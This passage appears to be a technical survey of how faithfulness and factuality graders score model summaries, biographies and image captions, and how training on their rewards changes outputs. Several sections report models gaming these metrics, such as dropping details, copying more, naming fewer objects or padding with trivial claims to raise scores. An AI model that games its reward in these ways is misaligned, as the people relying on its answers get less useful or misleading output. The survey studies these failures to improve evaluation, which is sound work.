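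*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) used real summaries instead of altered ones. The data came from FaithBench, which has 75 articles chosen because automatic graders often disagreed about them, with summaries of each by ten language models. Human annotators labelled unsupported content "benign" if it was true but absent from the article, "unwanted" if it was false or otherwise unsupported, and "questionable" if they couldn't decide. The researchers gave their grader, FaithJudge, nine other summaries of the same article with the human labels before it judged a new one.

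Even with this help, it rarely recognised benign additions. The table shows how it sorted the summaries when given two labels and when given three.

| Human label | Number of summaries | Accepted, two labels | Called consistent, three labels | Called benign, three labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent with the article | 203 | 176 | 179 | 4 |
| Benign | 84 | 50 | 51 | 10 |
| Unwanted | 396 | 74 | 84 | 18 |

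With a grader like this one, trying to spare true additions would have done more harm than good. If a developer used the three labels and accepted every summary that the grader called consistent or benign, this would let through 18 more summaries that people considered consistent or benign than the two-label version did, but also 28 more that they considered unwanted.

### Copying from the article

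A model can easily pass an entailment check by copying from the article. Maynez and colleagues pointed out that an article always entails its own first sentence, so a model that repeated that sentence every time would get a perfect score. *FEQA* (2020), which introduced a method of checking summaries by asking questions about them, also found that errors became more frequent as summaries shared less text with the source.

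Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021), in *Faithful or Extractive?*, tested whether methods said to make summaries more faithful only make them copy more. One of their datasets, Gigaword, pairs the first sentence of a news story with its headline. They sorted the training examples into four groups by the share of the headline's words that also appeared in the story, and trained a separate model on each group. The training did not reward faithfulness. The model trained on the headlines that copied least took 50% of its words from the source, and annotators called its headlines faithful 72% of the time. For the model trained on the headlines that copied most, the figures were 87% and 89%.

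These four models form a curve that shows how faithful a summarizer becomes through copying alone. Ladhak and colleagues compared two published methods with this curve. One drops training examples to which the model assigns very low probability, and the other trains only on words that a checker marks as supported. They raised faithfulness from 83.3% for an ordinary model to 87.2% and 86.3%, respectively, while the share of copied words rose by two or three percentage points. Both methods fell slightly below the curve, and the researchers concluded that most of the improvement came from copying.

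That conclusion is a little too strong for the Gigaword figures. The ordinary model lay even further below the curve, and two or three points of extra copying would not raise faithfulness by three or four points even where the curve is steepest. The comparison does show that neither method beat a model that had simply learned to copy more.

A summary can be faithful without copying, though. When the researchers used human judgments to pick the best of the four models' headlines for each story, the chosen headlines were 98% faithful and took only 64% of their words from the source. They also tested an automatic selector, which picked the least copied headline that a trained checker accepted. Its headlines were 84.2% faithful with 65% of words copied, so it copied less than the ordinary model and was about as faithful. It did this by explicitly preferring new wording, which an entailment score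 alone does not reward.

### Training on an entailment score

Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, used an entailment score as the reward in training. Their classifier has only two outputs, entailed and not entailed. The total reward for a summary is

$$r=(1-\alpha)\log P(\text{entailed})+\alpha\log\frac{\pi_0(\text{summary})}{\pi(\text{summary})}$$

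Here *π*₀ is the probability that the original model, trained on human summaries, would write this summary, and *π* is the probability that the new model, still in training, would write it. The second term lowers the reward for text that the original model would be unlikely to write. The weight *α* sets how close the new model has to stay to the original.

The table gives results on XSum for a model with 11 billion parameters. The human figures come from three raters for each of 100 summaries. The two trained versions also used different amounts of randomness when generating summaries.

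| | Original model | Trained, *α* = 0.2 | Trained, *α* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries the classifier accepted | 63.9% | 83.2% | 94.7% |
| Raters: article supports the summary | 27.3% | 39.0% | 56.6% |
| Raters: summary has the important content | 61.6% | 70.6% | 78.0% |
| Average length in words | 21.7 | 20.1 | 17.7 |
| Words that also appear in the article | 68.9% | 72.1% | 75.0% |

The summaries became up to 18% shorter and used more of the article's vocabulary, but the model did not start copying whole passages. Raters also thought the shorter summaries conveyed the important content better. The original model had learned from the journalists' opening sentences to add unsupported details, so its summaries contained a lot worth deleting. On a set of Reddit posts, where the classifier already accepted 94% of the original model's summaries, training shortened them by only 4%.

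Many of the changes made summaries less specific. Roit and colleagues examined 60 summaries whose verdict changed during training, nearly always from fail to pass. In 27 of them the model had dropped a detail, and in 13 it had replaced a detail with something broader. In a summary about two astronauts, "landed in Florida" became "returned to Earth". In another, about people being arrested, the model dropped "on suspicion of manslaughter".

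This pressure arises because the classifier does not reward information, so only the second term of the reward stops the model from writing less and less. Gaps in the article do not explain it, because a summary is supposed to contain only what the article supports. The second term was not enough for the smallest model, with 220 million parameters, whose summaries shrank to half the length of the human ones. The length of the larger models' summaries barely changed at the same *α*.

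Another possible safeguard is an additional reward for content. *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment* (2018) combined an entailment reward with one for sharing words with a human summary. The combination scored higher than entailment alone on every measure of word overlap, though partly because the reward now included overlap.

The large gap between the classifier's verdicts and the raters' shows that many additions also survived training. Most raters found unsupported content in 39 of the 100 summaries from the version with *α* = 0.1. In 28 of these, the unsupported content was a small addition, such as a name, a number or a role. One article mentioned Kevin O'Malley without giving his job, and the summary called him the Irish ambassador. Roit and colleagues believed the title was correct but still counted it as an error. Their classifier had accepted most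 of these additions, possibly because it relied on its own knowledge, as GPT-4o later did in the tests by Qi and colleagues. Training with such a grader does little to discourage additions that sound familiar, whether or not they are true.

### Rewards for matching a human text

Before entailment rewards, researchers often trained summarizers to match a human summary. The usual score was ROUGE, which counts the words or word sequences that the two summaries share. Because the human summary is the reference, a true and important point from the article can lower the score if the human summary leaves it out.

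Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, compared three ways of training a summarization model on CNN and Daily Mail articles. One model learned to predict the next word of human summaries, one learned from a ROUGE reward, and one learned from both. For each model, five people rated each of 100 summaries from 1 to 10.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | Readability | Relevance |
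|---|---|---|---|
| Next-word prediction | 38.3 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE reward | 41.2 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.9 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The ROUGE reward alone gave the highest ROUGE score and the worst summaries, which often trailed off into fragments, such as "In 11 races" followed by stray full stops. The reward did not make the summaries short. With a version of ROUGE based on pairs of words, nearly all of them ran to the maximum length. The researchers used the F1 form of ROUGE, which includes recall, so omitting content that appears in the human summary lowers the score.

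Overlap worked much better in *BLEUBERI* (2025), which used GRPO to teach pretrained models to follow general instructions. The reward was BLEU, a machine translation metric. BLEU measures precision, the share of an answer's word sequences that also appear in a reference text, and lowers the score if the answer is shorter than the reference.

On creative tasks, a model with seven billion parameters scored 66.7 after training with BLEU scores as the reward, compared with 67.2 after training with a learned reward model and 60.4 after direct imitation of reference answers. BLEU came close to the learned reward model even though it compared each response with a single reference answer, which might discourage originality because most creative requests have many good answers. Random rewards produced no meaningful gains on general instructions, so the BLEU scores must have carried useful information.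 Other overlap scores worked about as well.

The difference from 2017 has several possible explanations. The newer models could already write fluently, whereas Paulus and colleagues trained theirs on news articles without a pretrained language model. GRPO also cancels out any loss in score that all the answers to a request share, which may include much of the loss for wording that differs from the reference. Nobody has tested these explanations separately. The creative tasks don't show whether models trained on BLEU leave out true facts that the reference lacks.

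Training a model to match human-written text can also teach it the text's faults. In the study by Roit and colleagues, raters found that the article sufficiently supported only 24% of XSum's human-written summaries. The figure was 27% for summaries by the original model, which had learned from the human-written ones.

### Checking the request before the support

A benchmark can also stop a model from passing with an almost empty answer by first checking whether it did what the user asked. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025), from Google DeepMind and other Google teams, describes one that does this. Each prompt contains a document of up to 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and a request that needs a long answer, such as a summary or a rewrite. Judge models first disqualify answers that do not fulfil the request, then count each remaining answer as accurate only if the document supports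 all of it.

According to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), a review of AI benchmarks, the set has 1,719 examples from fields such as medicine, law and finance, about half of them private. Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were the original judges, and the benchmark combines their verdicts because a single judge might be biased. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) introduced a second version with the same prompts and newer judges. The prompt writers had instructions to avoid requests that need expert knowledge or creativity, so the document should contain everything the answer needs, which makes the strict rule easier to justify.

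If a user asks for a summary of a long report on Kilimanjaro, the answer "Kilimanjaro is in Tanzania" should fail the first check, although it would have perfect precision. But once an answer passes this check, more detail doesn't raise its score, and one unsupported claim fails the whole answer. Suppose each claim independently has a 98% chance of passing. An answer with ten claims then passes 82% of the time, and one with thirty claims passes 55% of the time. A model trained on this score would still do best by giving the least detail that fulfils the request.

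The second check also depends on how accurate the judges are. Tamber and colleagues gave GPT-4o a version of the benchmark's judging prompt and tested it on four sets of summaries that people had labelled. Its accuracy, averaged over supported and unsupported summaries, was 77%, compared with 50% for guessing. On FaithBench, the hardest set, it was 66%.

### The case for the strict rule

A reasonable objection to all strict grading of summaries is that added information can help the reader. A reader who doesn't know who Mr Juncker is would benefit from learning that he is President of the European Commission. Maynez and colleagues themselves argue that additions are acceptable if they are true and improve the summary. This argument is persuasive for general news summaries.

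The objection to treating unreferenced claims as false is less persuasive when people need to know where each statement came from. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) describes a student who asks an admissions assistant whether an overseas degree qualifies, what English score the university requires and whether a certain average grade is enough. The assistant's material covers only some of this. If the assistant fills the gap with a plausible figure, the student can't tell that the figure came from the model's memory and may be out of date or wrong for their case. The study therefore counts an added claim against the model even if the claim is true.

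The study is a small pilot with 30 cases about UK immigration, education and software. Each question has three parts, and the material covers one, two or all of them. Claude Haiku 4.5 and the small open model Llama 3.1 8B answered every case five times. With no instruction about how to use the material, Haiku made unsupported claims on 71% of the parts that the material did not cover, and Llama did so on 90%. Mohammadi then added one sentence to the prompt telling the models to answer only from the material and to say when it did not cover something. The rates fell to 0% for Haiku and 6% for Llama.

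The instruction did not make the models much less useful. Claude Haiku 4.5 still answered every part that the material covered, and Llama failed to answer 7% of them. A strict rule therefore doesn't have to produce vague answers. The model can give exact figures where the material has them and say where the material has none, so the user knows what to look up elsewhere. Graders also have difficulty recognising true additions, which is another argument for the rule.

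The errors that remained after the instruction were mostly small exaggerations, such as changing "most programmes require 6.5" to "the required score is 6.5". With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, the two models added unsupported claims to 2% and 8% of the parts that the material covered. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 judging the same answers, the rates were 17% and 19%. Strict graders also make mistakes. Mohammadi labelled 30 parts without seeing the verdicts and agreed with the weaker judge on 20 and with the stronger one on 22.

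A strict grader also has to accept an honest statement that the source doesn't cover something. RAGAS, a widely used tool, measures the share of an answer's statements that the source supports. But it counted "I don't have that information" as unsupported and gave less than full marks to all 20 answers that Mohammadi tested, including five that contained no unsupported claims. A model trained on that score would have a reason not to mention gaps in the source.

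## Biographies and long answers checked against Wikipedia or web search

A summary can be checked against its source article, but a model often writes biographies and explanations from memory, so the grader has to find a reference itself. Its verdicts then depend on where it searches and how much it finds. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) splits an answer into claims, looks for evidence on each one, gives each a verdict and combines the verdicts into a score, a pattern that later graders followed.

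### Splitting, searching and scoring

Min and colleagues asked three systems for biographies of 183 people who have Wikipedia pages. A language model split each biography into claims containing one piece of information each, and people corrected the list. Fact-checkers then looked for each claim in English Wikipedia. Their instructions were closed-world: "If the information is not in Wikipedia, click Not-supported." If a biography contains *n* claims and Wikipedia supports *S* of them, its precision is

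$$P=\frac{S}{n}$$

A model's FActScore is the average precision of the biographies it agreed to write. ChatGPT scored 58.3%. The score doesn't measure recall, and Min and colleagues note that a model can score higher by writing fewer facts or declining more often. They recommend publishing the number of facts and the share of refusals alongside the score.

Checking by hand cost about four dollars per biography, so the paper also introduces an automatic version. It retrieves five passages from the person's own Wikipedia page and asks a language model whether the claim is true, though the human fact-checkers could consult any Wikipedia page.

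SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), which Jerry Wei and colleagues published in 2024, replaced Wikipedia with Google Search so that it could grade answers on many topics. According to *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024), SAFE also added two steps. It rewrites each claim to make clear whom or what it refers to, then drops claims it classifies as irrelevant to the question. In a small test by Song and colleagues, SAFE dropped 11% of 211 claims, and more than half of the dropped claims were relevant.

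Their own grader, VeriScore, extracts only claims that evidence could prove true or false, so it ignores opinions, advice and figures of speech. It uses each claim as a Google query and checks it against the titles and snippets of up to ten results. All three graders reject a claim if they find no support for it, even if they find nothing against it.

Suppose a model writes about Clara Venn, a botanist invented for this example. Her Wikipedia article describes her as a botanist born in Leeds in 1874. A library catalogue on the web lists her 1909 guide to mosses. She also taught at a village school, but no website mentions it.

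| Claim in the answer | FActScore | SAFE | VeriScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| She was a botanist | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| She was born in Leeds | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| She was born in 1871 | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| She wrote a guide to mosses in 1909 | rejects | accepts | accepts |
| She taught at a village school | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| Mosses have no flowers | rejects | drops | accepts |
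| Her books are a breath of fresh air | rejects | rejects | ignores |
| **Precision** | 2/7 = 0.29 | 3/6 = 0.50 | 4/6 = 0.67 |

The answer contains one factual error, but its precision ranges from 0.29 to 0.67.

### A target number of claims

SAFE and VeriScore also add a form of recall. They have no list of what a good answer should contain, so they set a target number of supported claims, *K*:

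$$R_K=\min\left(\frac{S}{K},\,1\right),\qquad F_1@K=\frac{2PR_K}{P+R_K}$$

An answer with no supported claims scores 0. For answers with up to *K* supported claims, the formula simplifies to 2*S*/(*n*+*K*). If *K* is 8, the answer about Clara Venn scores 0.43 under SAFE and 0.57 under VeriScore.

Deleting the true claim about the school would raise the VeriScore result to 0.62, so the closed-world penalty remains. But F1@K penalizes uncertain claims much less than precision does. While the answer has fewer than *K* supported claims, an extra claim raises the expected score if its chance of acceptance is more than half the current score. For a score of 0.57, that threshold is 29%, compared with 67% under precision alone. A claim that is certainly true but has 40% coverage therefore raises the expected score under F1@K and lowers it under precision. Once the answer has *K* supported claims,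 recall can't rise further, and the stricter precision threshold applies.

The target therefore encourages length, but not specificity, because a decade still counts as much as an exact date.

The choice of *K* can affect a model's score more than the quality of its answers does. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark paper, cites results in which GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0 with *K* set to 64 and 66.4 with *K* set to 178. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision, 92.8%, but scored 73.5 with *K* set to 64.

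Song and colleagues set *K* to the median number of claims that the tested models made in each subject area, which is 32 for one set of factual questions and 11 for ordinary chatbot requests. *K* therefore reflects how much models usually write rather than how much a reader needs. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a model that answers briefly loses points if the other models write longer answers. One version of GPT-3.5 averaged 8.6 sentences per answer and scored 43.5, while another averaged 16 sentences and scored 56.0. Song and colleagues attribute the lower score to the shorter answers. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which uses VeriScore with GPT-5 as the grader, instead sets *K* to the median number of supported claims, which gives a lower target whenever models make many claims that the grader rejects.

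### What the graders reject

VeriScore originally had three verdicts. To see how often each occurred, Song and colleagues had people compare 320 claims from model answers with search results. The search results supported 176 claims, contradicted 9 and did not settle 135. Because so few claims were contradicted, the researchers merged the last two groups into "unsupported". About 94% of the unsupported claims were therefore unreferenced.

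More searching rarely settled the undecided claims. Song and colleagues took 15 of them and read the full web pages behind the snippets. This confirmed one claim, and two others were too vague to check. For the remaining 12, further searches found only weak evidence against one and nothing on the rest.

A vaguer claim isn't always safer with a grader that uses web search. The annotators could not confirm that a journal had published a systematic review about nicotine in 2019, because the claim did not identify the review. Explanations are also hard to confirm. A search result can show that Chuck Norris won a karate championship in 1968, but it is less likely to show that the win "solidified" his reputation. Training on these verdicts would reward a model for listing facts instead of connecting them.

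Some rejections without direct evidence are reasonable. Min and colleagues examined 30 claims by the search-based system Perplexity that their fact-checkers had rejected. Single sentences in Wikipedia contradicted 13 of them. The fact-checkers rejected another seven based on the whole page, often because it didn't mention something it should have if the claim were true. For example, Perplexity claimed that the actress Julia Faye appeared in the 1934 film *Cleopatra*, but neither her page nor the film's page mentioned this. Film credits are often fairly complete, so the omission is good evidence against the claim. Perplexity also claimed that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had donated to charities. His page didn't mention any donations, but an encyclopedia could easily leave them out.

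To estimate how many true claims Wikipedia lacked, Min and colleagues searched the web for 30 rejected claims that ChatGPT had made about little-known people. They found support for three, including the title of a memoir by Hibo Wardere. This suggests that the closed-world rule did little harm, but the result depends on how accurate the model was. If *p* is the share of claims that are true and *c* is coverage, the share of rejected claims that are true is

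$$\frac{p(1-c)}{1-pc}$$

If Wikipedia supports 70% of a model's true claims, and every unsupported claim is marked false, then 7% of the claims marked false are actually true for a model that is right 20% of the time, and 85% are for one that is right 95% of the time. The same gaps in Wikipedia therefore matter much more when the model is accurate.

ChatGPT's FActScore fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the least-known. This drop reflects both the model's errors and gaps in Wikipedia. *LLMPEDIA* (2026), a study of encyclopedias that language models wrote from memory, separated the two by judging each of 20,092 claims true, false or unverifiable. The share judged true fell from 94% for the best-known subjects to 56% for the most obscure, while the share judged false stayed below 2%. The study concludes that the model did not assert more falsehoods about obscure subjects, but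 its data can't establish this, because a source with nothing about a subject can't contradict false claims about it.

### The same claims against two references

The best evidence on how much the reference matters comes from *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), in which Amatya, Setty and colleagues retrained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, with five published methods for making models more factual. They asked the original model and the five retrained versions for biographies, and graded the claims with VeriScore against web search results. To find out how far they could trust the scores, they then used the same grading model to check the same claims against passages from each person's Wikipedia article.

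When Wikipedia replaced web search as the reference, average precision fell by about twenty points for every version that wrote at length. The original model made about 28 claims per biography. Web search supported 12.0 of them and the Wikipedia passages 5.5, and average precision fell from 35.1% to 14.0%. Web search also supported nearly all the claims that the Wikipedia passages supported. The passages supported only two fifths of the claims that web search supported, so their coverage of those claims is about 0.4 if all of them are true.

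The ranking of the models also changed with the reference. Two of the trained versions, FLAME and FactGRPO, had slightly lower precision than the original model when graded against the web but higher precision when graded against Wikipedia, and FactGRPO's gain on Wikipedia was statistically significant. Whether this training appeared to improve factual precision therefore depended on the reference. Among the versions that wrote at length, average precision graded against the web differed by only seven points, a third of the effect of changing the reference.

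The change in the models' order suggests that the Wikipedia passages covered some models' claims better than others'. If the passages had missed the same share of every model's true claims, all the scores would have fallen but the order would have stayed the same. The models whose claims were better covered may have kept to better-known facts, but Amatya and colleagues did not test this.

An earlier study, *FactAlign* (2024), replaced SAFE's Google Search with a Wikipedia search tool and reports very little impact on the results. The two versions' counts of supported claims had a correlation of 0.93, and their counts of unsupported claims 0.82. But correlations can be high even if one reference supports far fewer claims, as long as it lowers the counts by a similar proportion across responses. FactAlign also used questions about a range of topics, not only biographies.

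Amatya and colleagues found similar stability when they tested FactAlign's published model on such questions. The model beat the one it was based on by 2.7 points when answers were checked against web search and 3.1 points when they were checked against an index of 33 million Wikipedia passages. A large index therefore seems a safer replacement for web search than a single article, at least on those topics.

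A grader may miss facts that are in Wikipedia. To check against single articles, Amatya and colleagues searched for matching words in 25-word stretches, which can miss a fact phrased differently or spread over a page. Min and colleagues examined 30 mistakes by one version of their automatic grader, and in 70% of them the retrieved passages contained no direct evidence for or against the claim.

*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) compared the same model's accuracy on the same claims with and without the need to search for evidence. Accuracy was 17 to 29 points lower when the system had to search the full collection of evidence than when it received the evidence that annotators had selected. Letting the model plan further searches did not restore the lost accuracy. On Wikipedia, the drop came from claims labelled "not enough information", which a closed-world grader counts as false.

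### What counts as a wrong rejection

Amatya and colleagues also checked whether VeriScore's verdicts followed from the evidence. Two of the researchers independently labelled 300 claims, 50 from each version of the model, without seeing those verdicts. They judged each claim against up to ten search results and, for claims from biographies, passages from the person's Wikipedia article. They chose "supported", "not supported" or "cannot tell from evidence", and could not use their own knowledge or search further. The comparison with VeriScore counted "cannot tell" as unsupported.

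Where the two annotators agreed, they upheld 97% of VeriScore's acceptances but only 65% of its rejections. For the other 35% of rejections, both found that the search results supported the claim. The wrong rejections in this audit are therefore errors in judging the search results, not cases where the search missed evidence. If the audit had included the claim about Clara Venn's teaching, both annotators would have chosen "cannot tell", and VeriScore's rejection would have counted as correct even though the claim is true.

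The 35% is not the share of rejected claims that are true, because it excludes true claims with no evidence in the search results and could include false claims that a website repeats. It does show that graders sometimes miss evidence the search found, which adds to the errors caused by gaps in the reference. A true claim passes only if the search finds evidence for it and the grader recognises that evidence, so its chance of acceptance is lower than the chance that the reference covers it.

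VeriScore accepted about 43% of all the claims in the original model's biographies. If the audit's rates applied to all of them, the search results would support about 62%. This estimate is rough because the researchers chose the 300 claims to include equal numbers of accepted and rejected ones, and of relevant and irrelevant ones. The rates also leave out the 22% of claims on which the annotators disagreed. Still, Amatya and colleagues conclude that the precision VeriScore reports is, if anything, too low.

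### Choices that move the score

The scores also depend on how the grader treats answers with no claims. FAITH, one of the five trained versions, had learned from short answers and usually replied to requests for long ones with a word or a sentence. On a set of general factual requests, it averaged 0.1 claims per answer. Amatya and colleagues gave answers with no claims a precision of zero, which put FAITH at 10.1%. When they left those answers out, its precision rose to 78.1%.

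Leaving answers without claims out of the score, as FActScore does with refusals, rewards models for declining to answer, but counting them as zero gives an honest "I don't know" the same score as an answer in which every claim is false.

The target *K* had a similar effect. This table shows the F1@K of one set of biographies with different targets.

| Model | *K* = 5 | *K* = 14 | *K* = 20 | *K* = 29 |
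|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.442 | 0.398 | 0.371 | 0.331 |
| FactGRPO | 0.464 | 0.430 | 0.399 | 0.347 |
| FAITH | 0.164 | 0.068 | 0.049 | 0.034 |

All these targets are medians from different groups of models that Amatya and colleagues scored during the study. They fixed *K* at 20 for their main results. Adding one more trained model to the group would have raised *K* to 23 and erased FactGRPO's only significant gain over the original model. Developers can compare F1@K between studies only if the studies use the same *K*.

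Padding can raise the score too. VeriScore accepts true claims that have nothing to do with the question and counts near-duplicates separately. In one biography it accepted both "was a community leader" and "was an community leader". When Amatya and colleagues used a language model to remove irrelevant claims, precision fell by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on the general requests. These drops probably overstate the effect of irrelevant claims, because the annotators agreed with only 55% of the removals. The step that splits answers into claims is also unstable, and two runs on the same answers produced identical lists less than half the time.

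### Giving credit for the important facts

A target number can't distinguish an essential fact from a trivial one. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, propose measuring recall against a list of facts instead. Their method retrieves documents about the question, extracts facts from them and merges duplicates. A language model then rates each fact from 1 to 5 for its relevance to the question, *r*, and for its importance to the topic, *s*. The weight of a fact is

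$$w=\alpha\,\frac{r-1}{4}+\beta\,\frac{s-1}{4}$$

where *α* and *β* set how much each rating counts. Weighted recall is the total weight of the facts the answer covers, divided by the total weight of all the facts on the list.

Suppose the list for Clara Venn has three facts, and *α* and *β* are both 1. Her profession and her discovery of a new moss get the top rating on both scales, so each has a weight of 2. Her brother's job gets a 2 for relevance and a 1 for importance, which gives it a weight of 0.25. An answer with her profession and one of the other two facts has an ordinary recall of 0.67. Its weighted recall is 0.94 if the other fact is the discovery, but 0.53 if it is her brother's job.

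This measure also rewards specificity, which F1@K does not. The extraction prompt is written to extract specific facts, and the grader counts a fact as covered only if the answer states or clearly implies it, so "born in the 1870s" would not cover "born in 1874".

Jafari and colleagues tested six models and found that the models covered the most important facts better than the full list of facts. They also conclude that models do much better on precision than on recall, which holds for biographies and for one set of general requests. But on LongFact, the question set that came with SAFE, three of the six models had higher recall than precision.

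The list of facts is incomplete. It averaged only 7 to 11 facts per question, and Jafari and colleagues acknowledge that missing or conflicting documents can distort it. Gaps do less harm to recall than to precision, because a true claim that is not on the list earns no credit but is not penalized. But their method also measures precision against the documents retrieved for the question, so true claims missing from those documents lower the score. No model had a precision above 14.1% on biographies, and most of the rejected claims were unsupported by the documents rather than contradicted by them.

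A broader search for facts can fill some of these gaps. *Agentic Framework for Political Biography Extraction* (2026) builds its list of facts by collecting claims from biographies of the same official, checking them against archived sources and keeping those that pass. This resembles the pooling that TREC uses for search results. Any claim outside the final list still counts as an error.

### When the grader disagrees with the reference

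All these methods assume that the grader relies on the reference and not on its own knowledge. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Judging Against the Reference* by replacing the reference answers to short questions with wrong ones. If the correct answer was the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon, the new reference might be another goalkeeper, Jens Lehmann, or someone with no connection to football. A language model then graded one answer that matched the new reference and one that did not, so random guessing would score 50%.

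The table shows accuracy on science questions when the new reference was a random answer of the same type.

| Judge | Original reference | Wrong reference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3 30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3 30B with reasoning | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

The judges made most of their mistakes by rejecting answers that matched the wrong reference. When the researchers instead replaced the reference with what the judge believed, accuracy hardly changed, so the judges could follow the instructions when they agreed with the reference. A firmer instruction to use the reference reduced GPT-4o's accuracy loss on these science questions from 49 points to 34, while asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66.

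Lee and colleagues describe this as a fundamental limitation of model judges, but the problem is much smaller in at least one newer model, GPT-5, which lost less than three points on each of the four question sets. They also tested judges only on short answers, not on checking claims in long ones.

Min and colleagues had already seen a similar mistake in claim checking. Several versions of their grader accepted the claim that the architect Samuel Oboh is Nigerian, probably because of his name, although Wikipedia calls him Canadian. As with summaries, such a grader may accept claims that sound familiar, whether or not they are true, and true claims about obscure people would benefit least from this leniency.

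## Image captions checked against human captions

A grader can check a claim in an image caption by looking at the picture, whereas it has no easy way to check a claim in a biography when a web search finds nothing about it. If a model mentions a traffic light that no human caption mentions, anyone can check the photograph for one. Researchers can therefore measure how often graders reject true details, and can build graders that check details missing from the human captions instead of rejecting them.

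### Objects missing from the reference

Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, introduced CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), a widely used measure of false objects in captions. It works on COCO, a collection of photographs in which people have labelled objects of 80 types and written captions. A program searches a model's caption for these objects, using synonyms so that "player" counts as a person. It counts an object as hallucinated if neither the labels nor the human captions include it. The measure has two versions:

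$$\text{CHAIR}_i=\frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}},\qquad \text{CHAIR}_s=\frac{\text{captions with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

Suppose a caption mentions a laptop, a cup and a keyboard, but the reference has only the laptop and the cup. CHAIR_i is one third, and precision, which is 1 minus CHAIR_i, is two thirds. The closed-world rule applies only to the 80 object types, much like the local closed-world assumption in logic. A lamp is not one of those types, so CHAIR ignores it if the caption mentions one, whether or not the photograph shows it.

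Rohrbach and colleagues combined labels and captions because both have gaps. The labels include dining tables but not coffee tables, and people who write captions often leave objects out. Using only one source raised the measured hallucination rate, and the researchers considered the extra errors mostly spurious.

The combined reference still had gaps. Feng, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Do More Details Always Introduce More Hallucinations in LVLM-based Image Captioning?*, had the model LLaVA-1.5 describe 500 COCO photographs and inspected the objects that CHAIR flagged as hallucinated. They found that more than 55% of these objects had been flagged wrongly.

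Some of the wrong verdicts came from crude word matching. CHAIR counted a passenger in a description of seats for passengers, a car in a statement that there were no cars, and a bowl in "toilet bowl". *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the example of an empty park that "looks like a great place for people to enjoy a sunny afternoon", where CHAIR would count the people as a hallucination.

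Other wrong verdicts came from incomplete references. People had described a laptop without mentioning its keyboard, left out a small traffic light, or ignored the table things stood on. The 55% covers both causes, so it doesn't show how much harm the incomplete references did on their own. Recognising more kinds of object solves only part of the problem. *ALOHa* (2024), a later measure that isn't limited to the 80 types, still flagged an accurate phrase because the human captions didn't include it.

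Feng and colleagues argue that both problems are worst in detailed captions. Models tend to describe smaller objects later in a caption, and people are more likely to leave those objects out. Detailed captions also contain more decorative phrases for the program to misread.

But detailed captions probably also contain more real errors. Nguyen, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning*, measured CHAIR_i for an older model, InstructBLIP, with different prompts. It was 2% to 5% with prompts for a short caption and 26% to 27% with prompts for a detailed one. Even if 55% of the objects flagged in the detailed captions were really there, about 12% of all the objects mentioned would still be false. This is a rough estimate, because the 55% comes from a different model.

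### Lower CHAIR scores from shorter captions

A model can lower its CHAIR score by naming fewer objects. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by training InstructBLIP with two rewards, precision and F1, which both used the same object annotations.

| Reward | Precision | Recall | Captions with a hallucinated object |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 72.9% | 71.3% | 60.9% |
| Precision | 93.7% | 20.6% | 14.4% |
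| F1 | 93.2% | 70.2% | 17.8% |

Training on precision made the model leave out most of the objects it had mentioned before. Training on F1 gave almost the same precision with hardly any loss of recall. Both versions were checked against the same human captions, so gaps in those captions can't explain the difference. The model stopped mentioning objects because the precision reward gave no credit for including them. The study trained each version only once, but a gap of about 50 percentage points in recall is unlikely to be chance.

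The only omissions F1 penalises are those of objects in the reference. Captions from the model trained on F1 were still shorter, averaging 81 tokens compared with 110 for the original ones. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the shorter length mainly to the removal of redundant or false details. Their recall figure can't confirm this explanation, because it doesn't count true details outside the object list, such as colours and textures.

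Training a model to imitate reference captions can also make its captions shorter. In *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA*, Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi (2026) trained LLaVA-1.5 to prefer COCO's human captions to its own captions with hallucinated objects. They also penalised object words when the model's attention to the image was low. The share of captions with a hallucinated object fell from 37% to 23%, but average length fell from 61 words to 30 and recall from 0.78 to 0.70. They note that COCO's captions are shorter than the model's own, so the training favoured brevity as well as accuracy.

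Sandhu and colleagues' results for the original model show how much length alone matters. With a limit of 128 tokens, its captions averaged 84 words and 51% had a hallucinated object. With a limit of 64 tokens, the same model's captions averaged about 50 words and 28% had one. The trained version's rate at the 64-token limit was 21.5%, so training still helped, although its captions were also shorter than the original model's. They therefore report length and recall alongside CHAIR, as any comparison of captioning models should.

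### A better description with a worse score

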